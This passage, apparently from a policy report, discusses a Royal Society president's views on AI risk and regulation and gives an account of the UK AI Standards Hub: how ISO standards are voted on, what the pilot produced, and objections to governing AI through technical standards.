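Smith did not really answer this argument. He wrote of risks that "may, or may not, emerge", so he did not rule them out, but he did not estimate how likely they were. He also did not show that attention to them had taken money or effort away from work on bias or privacy. Some work addresses both kinds of risk. Red teaming, which he praised, can expose dangerous capabilities as well as misinformation.

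The Royal Society itself took a more balanced position, in a statement with the other three national academies. The *UK national academies joint statement on the UK's AI Safety Summit*, published by the Royal Academy of Engineering, calls for systems to deal with both immediate harms and "longer-term concerns surrounding existential risk". The academies put somewhat more stress on near-term risks, which they feared could erode trust and slow the adoption of useful technology. Smith was President when the Society signed, so he presumably accepted the wording. His article is probably best read as a complaint about priorities, not as opposition to work on long-term safety.

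### Explainability and regulation

Smith had more to say about explaining and regulating AI when he gave evidence to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee in September 2025. He suggested that people don't much mind if a program beats chess champions in ways they cannot follow, but that they might worry if a system doing surgery "could not explain why it was doing it". Leslie had made a similar point in 2019, when he told teams to match the depth of explanation to the stakes. As a scientist, Smith was also concerned about how a black box could fit with the principles of openness and reproducibility.

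Smith had mixed views on regulation. He wanted the government to go through existing rules "piece by piece" and find those that held back innovation, especially where other countries had no equivalent. In agriculture, for example, he thought rules rooted in fears about human genetic manipulation might be blocking other uses of genetics. He wanted to leave room for AI to produce "miraculous medical treatments", but he recalled the committees that had overseen the safety of medicines and wondered whether algorithms needed one too.

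Smith raised this as a question rather than proposing it. He said it needed thought and was part of a wider social debate that the Royal Society could not settle alone. Britain already had a regulator for medical products, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, and he did not explain what a new committee would add.

Smith was more definite about the future of general AI, telling the committee that a shortage of electricity and cooling water would stop data centres from expanding indefinitely, so the growth would "come to a natural end". There must be some physical limit, but we do not know how capable AI systems will be when they reach it, and better chips or algorithms could get more out of the same power. The limit is therefore a weak reason to worry less about extreme risks, if Smith meant it as one.

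## Setting up and running the AI Standards Hub

The Institute's third job for government under Smith was to help more people in Britain take part in writing technical standards for AI. In January 2022 ministers chose it to lead a pilot of the AI Standards Hub with the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) and the British Standards Institution (BSI). The Hub tracks and explains standards but does not write them, and it shows people how to influence the committees that do.

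### How countries agree on a standard

Many international AI standards come from SC 42, a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Its members are national standards bodies, and BSI represents the UK. By 2024 the committee had published 31 AI standards and was working on another 35, according to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024).

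An ISO standard begins as a proposal, and the committee's members have three months to vote on whether to take it up. A working group of experts then writes a draft, and the committee's members comment on successive versions until they reach consensus on the content. National bodies from all of ISO's full member countries then invite comments at home on a complete draft, and can vote on it. If it passes, a final yes-or-no vote follows before publication.

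In these last two votes, at least two-thirds of the committee's participating members must approve the draft, and no more than a quarter of all votes can be against it. For example, if 40 countries vote and 30 of them are participating members, at least 20 of those 30 must approve the draft, and 11 votes against from any of the 40 would defeat it.

Britain has one vote, so it can do little on its own in the final vote on a standard. It has more chance to influence the text earlier, while the working group is drafting it. The group's experts sit as individuals rather than national delegates, and a country probably gains influence by supplying people who know the subject and have time to take part.

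### Why ministers wanted a Hub

In its Strategy of September 2021, the UK government argued that shared standards could make trade easier by reducing the number of different national requirements a firm has to meet. It said they could also make products safer by defining accuracy, reliability or explainability, so that testers could check for it before a product went on sale. Ministers also saw standards as an "agile and pro-innovation way to regulate AI technologies" that would complement ordinary regulation. This suited the government's approach of leaving AI to existing regulators, who could all refer to the same document without waiting for a new law.

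Britain was already leading four AI projects at ISO and IEC through BSI, on subjects including bias and terminology, but few people outside the standards world took part. The AI Standards Hub surveyed more than 300 interested people in 2022. They thought standards were important, but most had very little experience of them. Since they were interested enough to answer, the wider AI industry probably knew even less.

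The government had promised only a pilot, which technology minister Chris Philp announced on 12 January 2022. The three partners then held six roundtables, with AI developers, large companies buying AI, start-ups, regulators, civil society and consumer groups, and standards experts. They launched the Hub on 12 October. The event drew 108 people in person and 916 online, according to *AI Standards Hub Evaluation 2023* (Taylor, Caeiro and Pagnacco, 2023), which the government commissioned from the consultancy Oxford Information Labs.

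The Institute coordinated the partnership, reported to the government and contributed its research on how AI affects society. BSI knew the procedures for developing standards and represented the UK at ISO and IEC. NPL brought expertise in measurement, which matters because a requirement for "accuracy" is of little use until people agree how to measure it. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport and the Office for AI backed the project, and the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology took it over in 2023. The pilot received about £1.3 million of public money, and the partners added staff time and other in-kind support.

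### What Smith claimed for standards

Florian Ostmann, then the Institute's director of AI governance and regulatory innovation, led its work on the Hub. Smith's public role was to make a short statement at each stage. In January 2022 he said that international standards would play an "increasingly crucial enabling role" in the adoption and governance of AI. He also wanted to build an "inclusive, multi-stakeholder community" around them, according to the UK government's *New UK initiative to shape global standards for Artificial Intelligence*.

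He went further at the launch in October, saying it was vital for AI to follow "commonly agreed and ethically sound standards" and that the Hub would "ensure that organisations and people are using AI responsibly", as Computer Weekly reported in *Turing launches government-backed AI standards information hub*.

The January claim is easier to defend, because standards can help people adopt and govern AI without settling every question about it. But the Hub could not "ensure" responsible use, since most standards are voluntary and it had no power to enforce them. Smith was quoted on launch day and may have meant only that the Hub would help. He also assumed that a standard could be both commonly agreed and ethically sound, which some critics doubt.

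### The four lines of work

The Hub organises its work under four headings. This is what it had produced by the end of its six-month pilot in March 2023, according to Taylor and colleagues:

| Line of work | What it offers | Output during the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| **Observatory** | Searchable databases of standards, policies and research | 346 standards, 98 policy documents and 71 research publications |
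| **Community** | Workshops, webinars and online forums | 13 events and 869 user accounts |
| **Training** | Online courses and live sessions | 7 e-learning modules |
| **Research** | Studies of standards and AI governance | 2 reports and 16 blog posts |

The Hub's main feature is its standards database, which had nearly 300 entries at launch and was searched more than 6,000 times during the pilot. Users can filter the entries, see what stage a draft has reached and sign up for alerts. The Hub's policy library includes Leslie's 2019 guide for public servants.

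### A small firm uses the Hub

A hypothetical twelve-person firm sells software for sorting job applications. A customer has asked whether the firm follows ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI in an organisation.

The firm finds the standard in the Hub's database. According to the Hub's entry for the draft, the standard covers any organisation, "regardless of size, type and nature", that provides or uses products or services involving AI. The standard therefore applies to the firm in the sense that the firm can use it. The standard itself does not require the firm to do so, although the customer might.

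The next step is to buy the 51-page text, which the IEC (2023) published on 18 December 2023. The firm would have to set up and keep improving a management system, which is a set of policies, responsibilities and regular checks. According to IAPP's *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, an organisation that wants a certificate must work out what affects its use of AI, who has an interest in it and which activities the system will cover. A certificate would show that the firm manages AI in an orderly way, but not that the software treats job applicants fairly.

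BSI offers certification, so it stands to gain when the Hub gets a firm interested in the standard. That does not make the Hub's information wrong, but the firm should know about BSI's stake before paying for an audit.

The firm is too late to comment on the draft of ISO/IEC 42001. A forum post on the AI Standards Hub's page for *Information Technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* gave the deadline for comments as 2 January 2023. But the firm could look for a related draft, such as BSI's *BS EN 18228 AI Risk Management*, a European document meant to help providers of AI systems. Anyone with a free account on BSI's website can read a draft and respond while it is open for comment. The firm might point to a clause written for companies with a separate risk department and suggest wording that a company of twelve could follow. BSI's AI committee, ART/1, handles the draft in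 Britain, and even if its members agreed with the suggestion, they would still have to persuade other countries.

### Activity and influence

Taylor and colleagues called the pilot "extremely successful", which is fair as a description of its activity. The Hub's website had about 15,100 visitors in six months, a respectable number for a dry subject, and its events had 801 live attendees, apparently not counting the launch. The forum for regulators may have been more valuable than either. Regulators had told the partners that they lacked the time to influence standards and did not understand them well enough. The forum grew from 21 participants to 71, from 25 regulatory bodies.

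There is much less evidence that the Hub changed the text of any standard. It recommended that users comment on four drafts, and users clicked through to drafts on BSI's website 793 times. The evaluation does not count the comments that followed or trace any of them to a final text. Serwano's *BS EN ISO/IEC 12792* reports that one Hub workshop aimed to shape two draft standards, including one on transparency, but does not identify any wording that the workshop changed.

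The government made the bigger claim that the Hub had "helped the UK have an internationally recognized voice" in AI standards, according to MLex's *UK's AI Standards Hub shown to be having global influence, government says*. Interviews and foreign governments' interest in the Hub gave the evaluators some support for this. But the survey behind it had only 29 respondents. Of the 24 who answered a question about the UK's voice in developing standards, about 16 agreed, and the evaluators counted any score from 6 to 10 as agreement. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 19 percentage points either way. This sample was not random, and the evaluators warned that people who had lost interest in the Hub were less likely to reply. Users of a British website are also not the best judges of what foreign committees think.

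A better test would be whether more British experts joined working groups after 2022 and whether committees accepted more of their proposals. The partners suggested measuring British participation in future.

### The Hub in 2026

Funding was the main worry when the pilot ended. The partners wanted the government to keep contributing, while officials wanted them to find other funders and take full ownership. Taylor and colleagues advised them to spend six months on a plan for the next two to three years. The AI Standards Hub still lists the science department as a supporter, but its description of itself gives no budget, so it is unclear who now pays for what. Innovate UK KTN's *AI Standards Hub* lists BridgeAI, a programme to help organisations adopt AI, as related to the Hub, though this does not show that BridgeAI funds it.

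The Hub has survived, and its international network is much wider than it was during the pilot, when it made contact with the US standards institute, the Standards Council of Canada and the OECD. In March 2026 it held its second global summit, in Glasgow and online, with partners including the OECD and the UN human rights office. Speakers came from bodies such as ISO, the African Union and Singapore's media and technology regulator. Again, this is evidence of meetings rather than of changes to standards.

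It is less clear who leads the Hub. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), which checks that certifiers are competent, has joined the three original partners. Ostmann has moved to the London School of Economics. The Glasgow speaker list had seven people from NPL and three from the Institute. NPL will also lead a new Centre for AI Measurement, according to Think Digital Partners' *NPL to lead new centre for AI measurement* (2026). NPL may therefore be taking on more of the Hub's work as the Institute turns towards defence, but this is a guess from job titles and a speaker list, and the Institute may still be the formal lead.

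In September 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the UN General Assembly that Britain would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek shared principles and standards for AI, according to B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026). He meant a political agreement between governments, which would not go through ISO's committees.

### Objections to governing AI by standards

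Unlike companies, most charities cannot pay staff to spend years on a standards committee. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes the European committee that writes standards for the EU's AI Act as drawn largely from industry. Academics and campaigners can join, but often lack the resources or do not know that they can. Funding cuts may since have "hollowed out" civil society, according to *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026). Standards can also be expensive to read. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) reports that fourteen AI standards cost its researchers about $2,500.

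One reply is that ISO's process at least includes many countries, with Brazil, India and Saudi Arabia among those taking an active part. *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives another, that wide participation takes a very large investment, but so does making law in a parliament. The Hub tried to make participation easier by offering free training. That helps people who don't know how standards work, but does less for those who don't have the time. After the pilot, the partners still reported limited involvement by civil society.

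Wider participation would not resolve the more basic objection in *Regulatory Markets*, that private bodies unaccountable to the public should not set these rules. The objection matters most where the law relies heavily on standards, as in the EU, and less where firms can ignore them.

Standards also take a long time to produce. Work on ISO/IEC 42001 had begun by September 2021, but the standard came out more than two years later, after ChatGPT had changed what most people meant by AI. UKAS took nearly two more years to accredit a first certifier for the standard, BSI, as ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025) reported. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, late standards were a key reason the EU delayed the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems.

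*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) points out that much of the slowness in setting standards comes from trying to be inclusive and transparent, and from wanting to avoid hasty standards that obstruct innovation. It suggests that government AI safety institutes could add speed and resources. A committee that consults more outsiders will usually take longer, but it could reduce the problem by concentrating on things that change slowly, such as shared vocabulary. ISO/IEC 42001 may age fairly well because it deals with how organisations are managed rather than with any particular kind of model.

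The hardest objection to answer is that many questions about AI are not technical. *Regulatory Markets* would leave it to engineers to reduce the risk of a driverless car losing control, but argues that governments are handing standards bodies far more controversial matters. The bodies have often avoided such matters. According to *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025), they have confined fundamental rights and ethics to non-binding technical reports.

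*Considering Fundamental Rights* takes the opposite view, that firms need clear guidance on assessing how AI affects people's rights and that standards could provide it. This is convincing for procedures. A standard can set out steps for finding out whom a firm's system affects, testing whether it makes more mistakes about some groups than others, and recording what the firm decided. An international committee would find it much harder to decide how large a difference is acceptable, because the answer depends on what the system is for and on values that countries do not share.
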